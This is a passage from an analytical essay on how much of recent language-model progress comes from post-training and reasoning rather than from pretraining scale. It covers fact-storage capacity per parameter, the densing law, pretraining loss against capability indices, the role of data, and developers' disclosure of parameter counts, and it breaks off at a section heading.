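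This result is the closest evidence to the frontier, and it suggests that RL doesn't always narrow a model, even when it follows a short fine-tuning phase. Cursor never trained on the same problem twice, which may have helped, since the smaller models often lost abilities when trained repeatedly on the same problems. But the result covers only programming, and several attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would catch up after hundreds of attempts.

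## Why stored facts depend on size more than reasoning does

Cursor's gains came in programming, where software can check the results. The third meaning of "substitute" is much broader, since it requires post-training to improve every ability as much as a larger pretraining run does. Factual knowledge is the most likely exception. DeepSeek-R1 scored twice as high as V3 on competition mathematics but only about five points higher on SimpleQA. The smaller gain on SimpleQA might only reflect what DeepSeek chose to train on, but there is a more basic reason to expect post-training to add less factual knowledge.

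### What a model can work out and what it has to store

A table of the sums of all million pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 takes about 11 million bits. The method of carrying digits fits in a few lines and works for larger numbers too, so a model that learns the method doesn't need the table. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of 2¹⁰⁰, which a model may get right because it has memorised the 31 digits or because it can calculate them.

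An arbitrary fact offers no such shortcut. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses the year in which an institution was founded. General knowledge may narrow the answer to about 500 years, but picking one of them still takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Knowing the year for one museum doesn't help with the next. Li therefore divides a model's parameters into three parts:

N = N_fact + N_proc + N_ling

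A model's parameters can be divided into three parts, which hold facts, procedures such as reasoning, and competence in language. Better training methods can reduce the number of parameters needed for procedures and language, but facts still need enough parameters to hold the information they contain. This division is a simplification, since the same parameters may serve several purposes.

The same arithmetic makes RL a poor way to teach facts. A model that knows only the 500-year range would guess the right year about once in 500 attempts, and the reward would carry no information about any other institution. One sentence of text supplies the year immediately. A developer can add facts after pretraining by fine-tuning on text that contains them, but the model still needs the capacity to store them.

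### How many bits a parameter holds

To measure how much a model stores, researchers need text whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities contains 16 bits, and the other random details bring the total to about 48. The city of work adds almost nothing, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Once a model has stored the cities of the 263 employers, it can work out anyone's city of work from their employer.

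Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on these biographies and calculated, from each model's accuracy, the least information it must have stored. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their width or depth. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. The biographies of 20 million people, including their names, contain roughly a billion bits, which would need about 500 million parameters at the higher rate.

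Morris and colleagues used random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured memorisation by how much the model helps to compress the data:

memorised bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it

They enlarged the dataset until this total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels, which gave only 0.78 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter depends on the model and on what it stores, but in all three studies storage grew roughly in proportion to model size.

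At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters holds 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates.

| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Storage in 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 250 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 125 GB |
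| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 98 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, parameters compressed to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 88 GB |

These are long extrapolations. The models for which Morris and colleagues list capacities had fewer than 7 million parameters.

How many facts a mixture-of-experts model can store depends mainly on its total parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than a dense model of the same total size would, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

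Even 250 gigabytes is far less than the text used to train a frontier model. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 could store about 2.1 trillion bits from its 15.5 trillion training tokens, or 0.13 bits per token. That is too little to keep most of the wording, so the model has to rely on general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text, they found that once a model's capacity was full, it retained less about individual passages and began to generalise.

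But 250 gigabytes is far more than an encyclopedia needs. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. So lack of space can't be the only reason much larger models get facts wrong.

The training text probably explains much of this, because most facts appear in it rarely and among a lot of useless material. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, models stored 20 times less about facts they had seen 100 times, but only 1.3 times less about facts they had seen 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A developer can therefore fit more facts into a model of the same size by choosing, labelling or repeating text, as Moonshot did when it rephrased encyclopedia articles for Kimi K2. These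 methods are still part of pretraining, and repetition takes compute. There are also a great many obscure facts. Bojie Li cites an estimate that storing everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### The densing law

On many other tests, new models match older ones several times their size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, then used larger open models to help predict the score that a reference model of any size would reach. A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. From this they define

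capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues tested 29 open base models on five benchmarks covering academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date followed

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A was about 0.007, so density doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. This trend, called the densing law, implies that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves in the same time. Over a year, it would fall from 70 billion to about 5.4 billion. In one case, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

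This doesn't show post-training replacing pretraining, because all 29 models were base models. Tsinghua University, where much of the team works, attributes rising density to better architecture, training algorithms and data processing. The law also measures only size, not training compute. Effective size is based on a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a small model's density by training it on much more text. That may take as much compute as training a larger model on less text. Xiao and colleagues add that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

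### Recall of obscure facts at a fixed size

If arbitrary facts can't be compressed, the densing law should fail on a test that measures almost only recall of such facts. Bojie Li built such a test, mainly to estimate the size of closed models. It originally had 1,400 questions, but Li later removed 89 as ambiguous or wrong. The questions range from well-known facts to the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists.

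Li then took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

β₁ is the change in recall for each tenfold increase in parameters, and β₂ is the change for each later month of release among models of the same size. In the fit without release dates, β₁ was 0.149, or about 15 percentage points. If density on this test doubled every 3.5 months, the rate Li uses for the densing law, β₂ would be about 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or +0.0129 a month, which is about 15 points a year.

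The measured coefficient was +0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. The data therefore don't show that newer models of a given size recall obscure facts better than older ones. Slow progress is still possible. At the upper end of the interval, recall would rise by about 4 points a year, and the size needed for a given score would halve roughly every 14 months, which is a quarter of the densing rate.

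An independent reanalysis of an earlier version, with 96 models, upheld the result. It still held after adjusting for developer and model family, and after excluding the open models that Li had used to sort the questions by difficulty.

Li's scoring gives no credit for declining to answer, so it could understate improvements in stored knowledge if newer models more often admit that they don't know. The regression also can't fully separate size from training, since developers often train larger models with more compute. But developers have trained models of a given size on more text over time, and if that had added many obscure facts, release date should have had a clearer effect.

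Longer thinking improved recall only slightly. Li compared 30 models with and without a thinking mode. Thinking raised recall in 18 of them and by 2.3 points on average, but the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions. Thinking may help a model find a fact it has stored, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored.

For a model without outside tools, this is strong evidence against the third meaning of "substitute". Post-training and longer thinking have greatly improved reasoning, while recall of obscure facts still depends mainly on the model's size and its pretraining data.

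### Reasoning without written steps

Some reasoning also depends closely on pretraining. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI base models with lower perplexity, which is another way of expressing the pretraining loss, reason better without writing out their steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can do without written reasoning.

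Written reasoning, by contrast, greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering perplexity, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer can therefore make a model solve harder problems either by improving the base model, so that it does more of the work before writing anything, or by training it to write out more steps. Writing out more steps is a good substitute if the user can wait and pay for a long answer, but it is less useful if the answer has to be immediate. Unlike the results on obscure facts, these findings concern how well pretraining worked rather than how many parameters the model has. Better data or training methods can lower perplexity without making the model larger.

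### Looking facts up instead

A model doesn't have to store a fact that it can look up. Early results were mixed. Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3 at completing factual statements, mostly by querying a separate question-answering system, but scored below it on general-knowledge questions, where Toolformer used a search engine. But Bojie Li cites 2023 research in which models were unreliable on less popular facts and retrieval succeeded where their memory failed. Developers now treat web search as a central skill, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists browsing among that model's main strengths. Post-training can partly make up for a smaller memory by teaching a model to use search.

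Search works best when a question makes clear what information is missing and a reliable source contains the answer. For a rarely needed fact, searching is also much cheaper than enlarging the model. Li estimates that ten times as many parameters would add only about 15 points of recall.

Recalling a fact takes less computation than looking it up. Kimi K2 performs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to read 10,000 tokens of search results, roughly 1,000 times as many as it needs to write a ten-token answer. A developer would therefore want the model to store facts that come up constantly and look up the rest.

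Search can't help if the fact isn't in any source the model can reach, or if the model has to work offline. The model may also fail to search because nothing in the task prompts it to. Suppose a patient's notes mention two drugs that are dangerous together. If a doctor asks whether the drugs interact, a search will probably find the answer, but if the doctor asks only for a summary of the notes, a model that has never stored the interaction may have no reason to look for it. A developer could train the model to check every pair of drugs, but the same problem would remain wherever nobody had foreseen the need for a check.

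## What successive frontier models show

The experiments that most clearly separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL use models far smaller than commercial ones. Frontier releases are the only evidence at full scale, but developers change many things between releases and disclose few of them. The evidence improved in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Anthropic published a curve for its Claude models in December. Outsiders can now check whether a developer's base models improved at the same time as its finished models.

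### Loss beside capability

OpenAI reports a loss on held-out code from its own codebase of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a much later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, GPT-4's base model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^−0.91, or 40%, and the later model gave it 47%.

Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on RL. He therefore set it beside Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics tests:

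chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating them together makes it possible to compare models evaluated on different tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, gives these figures:

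| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while pretraining loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but gained only 10 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of o3's gain to RL. A regulatory limit on pretraining loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

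The near-equal losses also make it safer to assume, as Epoch AI and Ord both had to, that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from base models no better than those of their predecessors. They don't prove that the base models were identical, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models and their losses are also within 0.01 of each other.

### GPT-4.5 and the models built on an older base

The table sorts the main claims about these models' training by source. "Developer" means the company disclosed the claim, "report" means an outside publication stated it as fact, and "estimate" means someone inferred it from indirect evidence.

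| Model | Claim about its training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Lower loss than GPT-4o | Developer |
| GPT-4.5 | About ten times the pretraining scale of earlier models | Estimate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Less than 10²⁶ FLOP, for a few tens of millions of dollars | Developer |
| o1, o3 and GPT-5 | All built on the base model of GPT-4o | Report |
| Grok 4 (2025) | RL compute almost as large as pretraining compute | Estimate |
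| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Less training compute than GPT-4.5 | Estimate |
| Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Less post-training than other leading developers' models | Estimate |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | A new base model | Developer |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | Larger than Claude Opus | Report, from a leak |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Less than 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | A different base model from GPT-5.5 | Estimate |
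| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's largest training run | Developer |

Doubts about GPT-4.5 began before its release. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected press reports from late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs. According to one, OpenAI's Orion, which became GPT-4.5, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis, however, wrote that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as expected, but that Anthropic used it to generate training data and rewards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Both accounts could be true, because a large model can follow the scaling trend and still improve too little to justify the cost of serving it.

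GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Transformer quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. In his essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord notes that OpenAI then "quietly retired" it. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at what would have been called GPT-5.

The published loss shows that GPT-4.5's base model was better than GPT-4o's, so the larger run worked as intended. OpenAI's difficulty was that reasoning training had meanwhile raised an older base model's scores by about twice as many points, with much less compute.

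Kourabi and Patel claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share GPT-4o's base model. OpenAI's loss chart is consistent with this claim. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi finds little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

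This goes slightly too far, because loss doesn't show how much compute a base model took to train. A developer that reaches the same loss with half the compute has improved its pretraining, but the line on the chart stays flat. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer puts 5% more text into each token, an equally good model has a loss per token about 5% higher, or 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the flat line between those two models could hide an improvement.

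GPT-5 also broke OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered generation, which would have required 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would be more than 50-fold over the same period, but the models trained with the most compute were not always the best. Anthropic told a writer quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about five times GPT-4's compute, and that future models would be much bigger.

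According to a LessWrong comment, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, RL compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If so, when xAI released Grok 4, it had little room left to increase RL compute without much effect on its total budget. The comment predicts a one-time boost from this growth in RL compute, worth less than a year of progress on the longer trend.

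Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken less than 5% as much compute as pretraining at release, and that Google raised the amount for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with other developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless scored 154 on the ECI in November 2025, compared with 150 for GPT-5 three months earlier. Google thus apparently reached the frontier mainly by improving pretraining, whereas OpenAI got there by heavy post-training on an old base model. The evidence for Google is weaker because it relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates. In November 2026, thezvi was still calling on Google to publish its losses, which outsiders would need to place Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 on a curve like OpenAI's.

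### New base models in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the data for METR. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 takes about 15 months at the earlier rate and about two months at the later one.

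Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart, which comes from inside a closed laboratory, as evidence that pretraining is still improving. This seems right for loss. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out code set is small. thezvi doubts Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

According to thezvi, the improvement began with GPT-5.3. OpenAI described GPT-5.5, which followed in April 2026, as a new base model, but its loss was close to GPT-4.5's. GPT-5.6 improved on that considerably. Microsoft measured MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, which it considered close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. If Microsoft is right, the loss fell by about 0.06 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

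Independent evidence also suggests that GPT-5.6 had a new base. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tested models with eight-option multiple-choice questions about events on particular days. For dates after a model's training text ends, its accuracy should fall towards the one in eight expected from guessing. The GPT-5.6 models had a different cutoff from GPT-5.5, and the post infers that OpenAI finished the GPT-5.6 base model around late February 2026.

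OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its largest training run and says it used more than 100,000 GPUs. In the announcement, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not say how much each contributed. In a later account of the loss curve, OpenAI is more specific about pretraining and attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that automate research.

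A year earlier, Epoch AI had forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because RL could not keep using so little compute for much longer and OpenAI was adding many GPUs. Epoch AI also said that a shortage of good text or RL tasks, among other things, could prove the forecast wrong. If Astra was OpenAI's largest run, it used more compute than GPT-4.5 and the forecast was correct.

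The size of the increase is unknown, because compute can't be calculated from the number of GPUs without the type of chip and the length of the run. Ord's factor of ten would put GPT-4.5 at roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Nesov's figures, 100,000 H100 chips would exceed that in a little over two months, and newer chips would do so sooner. Astra belongs to a series with rapidly falling loss, so it probably had a larger or better pretraining run, but the amount of compute used for pretraining or RL can't be inferred from this.

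### What is known about Claude

Anthropic has disclosed less about individual models. *AI #162*, by thezvi, reported that a leak in spring 2026 revealed Claude Mythos, a model larger than Opus that Anthropic believed to be a step change in cybersecurity. The leak gave no account of the model's data or post-training, so it doesn't establish whether Mythos's abilities come from its size.

According to Kaplan's essay, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Three years of fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have led to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic therefore improved most of its models with far less compute per model than that trend implied. Some may have learned from larger models whose compute the figure omits. Claude Fable 5.2 could have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, since Kaplan places it above Haiku, Sonnet and Opus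 in pretraining scale.

Based on the quiz on knowledge cutoffs, its author suggested that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards came from one pretraining run, with text ending in late December 2025. A shared cutoff is better evidence of shared data than of a shared run. Models of different sizes can't be the same network, but a developer can train several on the same text or distil the smaller ones from the largest.

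METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### The pace of progress with old and new base models

If pretraining determines how fast models improve, the ECI should rise faster when a developer introduces better base models. Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough test of this using OpenAI's models. The last column is the gain divided by the length of the period.

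| Period | Base model and post-training | Gain on the ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o, March 2023 to May 2024 | Similar loss, no reasoning training | 2.6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, May 2024 to August 2025 | Reportedly the same base, reasoning training added | 21.2 | 17 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, August 2025 to April 2026 | New base introduced, reasoning training continued | 11.7 | 17 |

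The large change in pace came between the first two periods. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but even the most favourable ends of both error ranges put the first period's gain below 9 points a year. The pace therefore at least doubled, which coincided with reasoning training and longer thinking, while the loss stayed almost flat.

The new base had brought no further acceleration by April 2026. Given the error range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the pace in the last period could be anywhere from 13 to 21 points a year, and for part of that period models such as GPT-5.2 still used the old base. The Pro version also uses extra inference compute. The new base may still have helped keep the pace steady by replacing the easy gains from RL, if those were running out as Epoch AI and Ord expected.

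Kaplan's figures can be used to estimate the score of a model with both a base as good as GPT-4.5's and reasoning training. GPT-4o had an older base and ordinary post-training. GPT-4.5 had a better base with ordinary post-training, while o3 had the older base with reasoning training. If the two gains simply add, a model with both should score 159, which is GPT-4o's 127 plus 10 for the better base and 22 for reasoning training. The nearest real example is GPT-5.5, whose loss was similar to GPT-4.5's. Its Pro version scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's version of the index, which suggests that the two kinds of improvement can be combined without cancelling each other out. But GPT-5.5 also came after another year of work on RL, and the two versions of the index differ by nearly two points for GPT-4o.

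Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using models from all leading developers, and tested how well each kind predicted later results. Progress sped up on three measures, and one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest described it best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which had only about a year of earlier data. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, which is unlike the tasks developers have concentrated on in RL.

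A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1, which reasoning models alone would not easily explain. The statistical method may be partly responsible for the early date, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump tends to bend too early when the data contain a jump.

OpenAI's loss fell faster than its earlier trend in 2026, but the ECI stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model that gains little from writing more could have a much better base but only a normal improvement in its score. METR describes the note containing this hypothesis as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

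Growth in the index did accelerate at Anthropic. METR's assessment, as summarised by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but including unreleased models makes steady acceleration look more likely. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with research, which could improve both pretraining and post-training.

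### Why the releases cannot isolate a cause

The main inputs to AI have grown together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth at about fivefold a year for the compute of the largest runs and 2.5-fold for the size of datasets, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Suppose a capability score depends on compute C and data D in this way:

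score = constant + α × log₁₀ C + β × log₁₀ D

At those growth rates, the score rises by 0.70α + 0.40β each year. A rise of 15 points a year fits α = 21 and β = 0, but fits α = 0 and β = 38 just as well. More releases on the same trend don't help distinguish these cases, because they all combine the two inputs in the same proportion. Estimating α and β separately requires models that depart from the trend, such as GPT-4.5 and o3.

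Even those comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI increased RL compute, but o3 also generated far more text before answering. Epoch AI warns that its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models has the same problem, because heavier RL, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

Tools and test settings also make it hard to trace gains to a particular stage of training. OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of tests, and the gains are very uneven. The score rose from 7.8% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of adapting to unfamiliar environments, and from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench and from 60.9 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. We can't work out from this pattern how much each stage contributed.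 Targeted training may explain some of the unevenness, since a better base should help more broadly. But OpenAI also ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 through software that changed two of the test's settings, and gave the model a new way to keep notes and search earlier context in its programming tool. Some tests may simply have had little room for improvement.

### Data as a rival explanation

Better training data could explain much of what people credit to larger pretraining runs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the contributions of data and model design from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made pretraining 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The early web data was only about 9 billion tokens, mostly the text used for GPT-2. By 2025, open datasets such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet,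 and their makers trained a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year over six years. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of it. But the compute budget was tiny, about 1/300,000 of what Kimi K2's pretraining used. According to the podcast's essay, these results don't show that work on model design mattered much less, because saving compute was not necessarily its main contribution.

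Scale matters because some improvements help large models more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, leaving most of the estimate unexplained.

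Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network at different scales. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to an Epoch AI essay on software progress. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes: the move to transformers and the better balance of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP could therefore understate what model design contributes at the frontier. But the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data in the same way.

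The Epoch AI essay defines software progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Its author's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. One of the author's papers assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. This assumption is false and may bias the paper's estimate considerably.

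If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The author finds it hard to explain such a gain by design changes alone, and suspects that much of it comes from filtered text, synthetic data and distillation. Models also kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than innovations that only help at larger scale.

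Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* extends the argument to RL. In this view, RL is a way to produce data, because the developer uses compute to find successful attempts and then trains the model to predict them. As evidence, the essay notes that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by querying a public model, but not private training methods. This is a reasonable explanation for quick imitation. But if every successful attempt counts as data, the theory is no longer an alternative to the claim that RL drives progress, because both describe the same process.

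Later base models can also learn from what earlier models discovered through RL. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI puts data from its post-training programmes back into mid-training, and that developers reuse records of earlier RL runs in the same way. This reuse may account for some of the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss on code in 2026.

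## What developers disclose about model size

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish pretraining losses for models whose parameter counts they keep secret. The counts quoted for those models come from other sources, which vary widely in reliability. Published weights are the best evidence because anyone can count the parameters. A technical report is nearly as good if it describes the network in enough detail for readers to check the total. An executive may well know the right number but can round it, exaggerate it or describe a plan that later changes. A leak is only as reliable as the person who passed it on, and nobody can identify that person when the number is a rumour.

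### Counts that anyone can check

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, together with a technical report, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). The model card for *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. It also describes the network closely enough for a rough check. Of the 93 layers, 92 contain 896 experts each. An expert in this kind of network normally consists of three grids of numbers, here 3,584 by 3,072, so the experts hold

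3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters

That is 97% of the stated total, and the rest of the network can easily account for the other 3%. Anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters exactly.

Published counts can still differ slightly, though much less than estimates for closed models, which often differ several-fold. DeepSeek's documentation for *DeepSeek-V4* confirms the 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters of V4-Pro, but lists 285 billion total for V4-Flash, where the technical report has 284 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes that the card for the August version of V4-Pro lists 1.7 trillion. Rounding, a change to the model or a different choice of components to count could each explain a gap of this size.

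OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, but hardly anyone doubts that it has 175 billion parameters. The 2020 paper lists 96 layers and a width of 12,288. For a dense network of this design, the parameter count is roughly 12 × layers × width², which comes to 174 billion. The report on *Kimi K2* also gives the number of training tokens, so readers can estimate the pretraining compute as well as the size.

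### Why closed developers stopped

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model without a published parameter count, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for omitting the model's size and most other details of training. A month later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason, comparing the race for more parameters to the earlier race for higher processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end.

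These explanations are compatible, because a parameter count can be a poor guide to a model's quality and still be useful to competitors. A rival that knew a model's total and active parameters could estimate how much memory and computation it needs and, using its price, how much profit the developer makes. The safety argument is weaker for withholding the count alone than for withholding a full description of the training method, because no one could work out how to build a model just from knowing that it has 2 trillion parameters.

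OpenAI still publishes parameter counts when it publishes weights. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters. Google does the same for its open Gemma models. Google reported 540 billion parameters for PaLM in 2022, but gave no count for PaLM 2 a year later or for the main Gemini models since. It has disclosed that some Gemini models are mixture-of-experts models, but not their total or active parameter counts.

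Anthropic published research on models of up to 52 billion parameters before it launched Claude, but it has never disclosed the parameter count of a commercial Claude model. Its system cards, the documents that accompany each release, mostly cover tests and safeguards. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train doesn't reveal their size either. By the 6ND rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 167 trillion tokens or one with 1 trillion on 17 trillion tokens, and either model could have many more parameters in total.

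### Musk's figures for his own models

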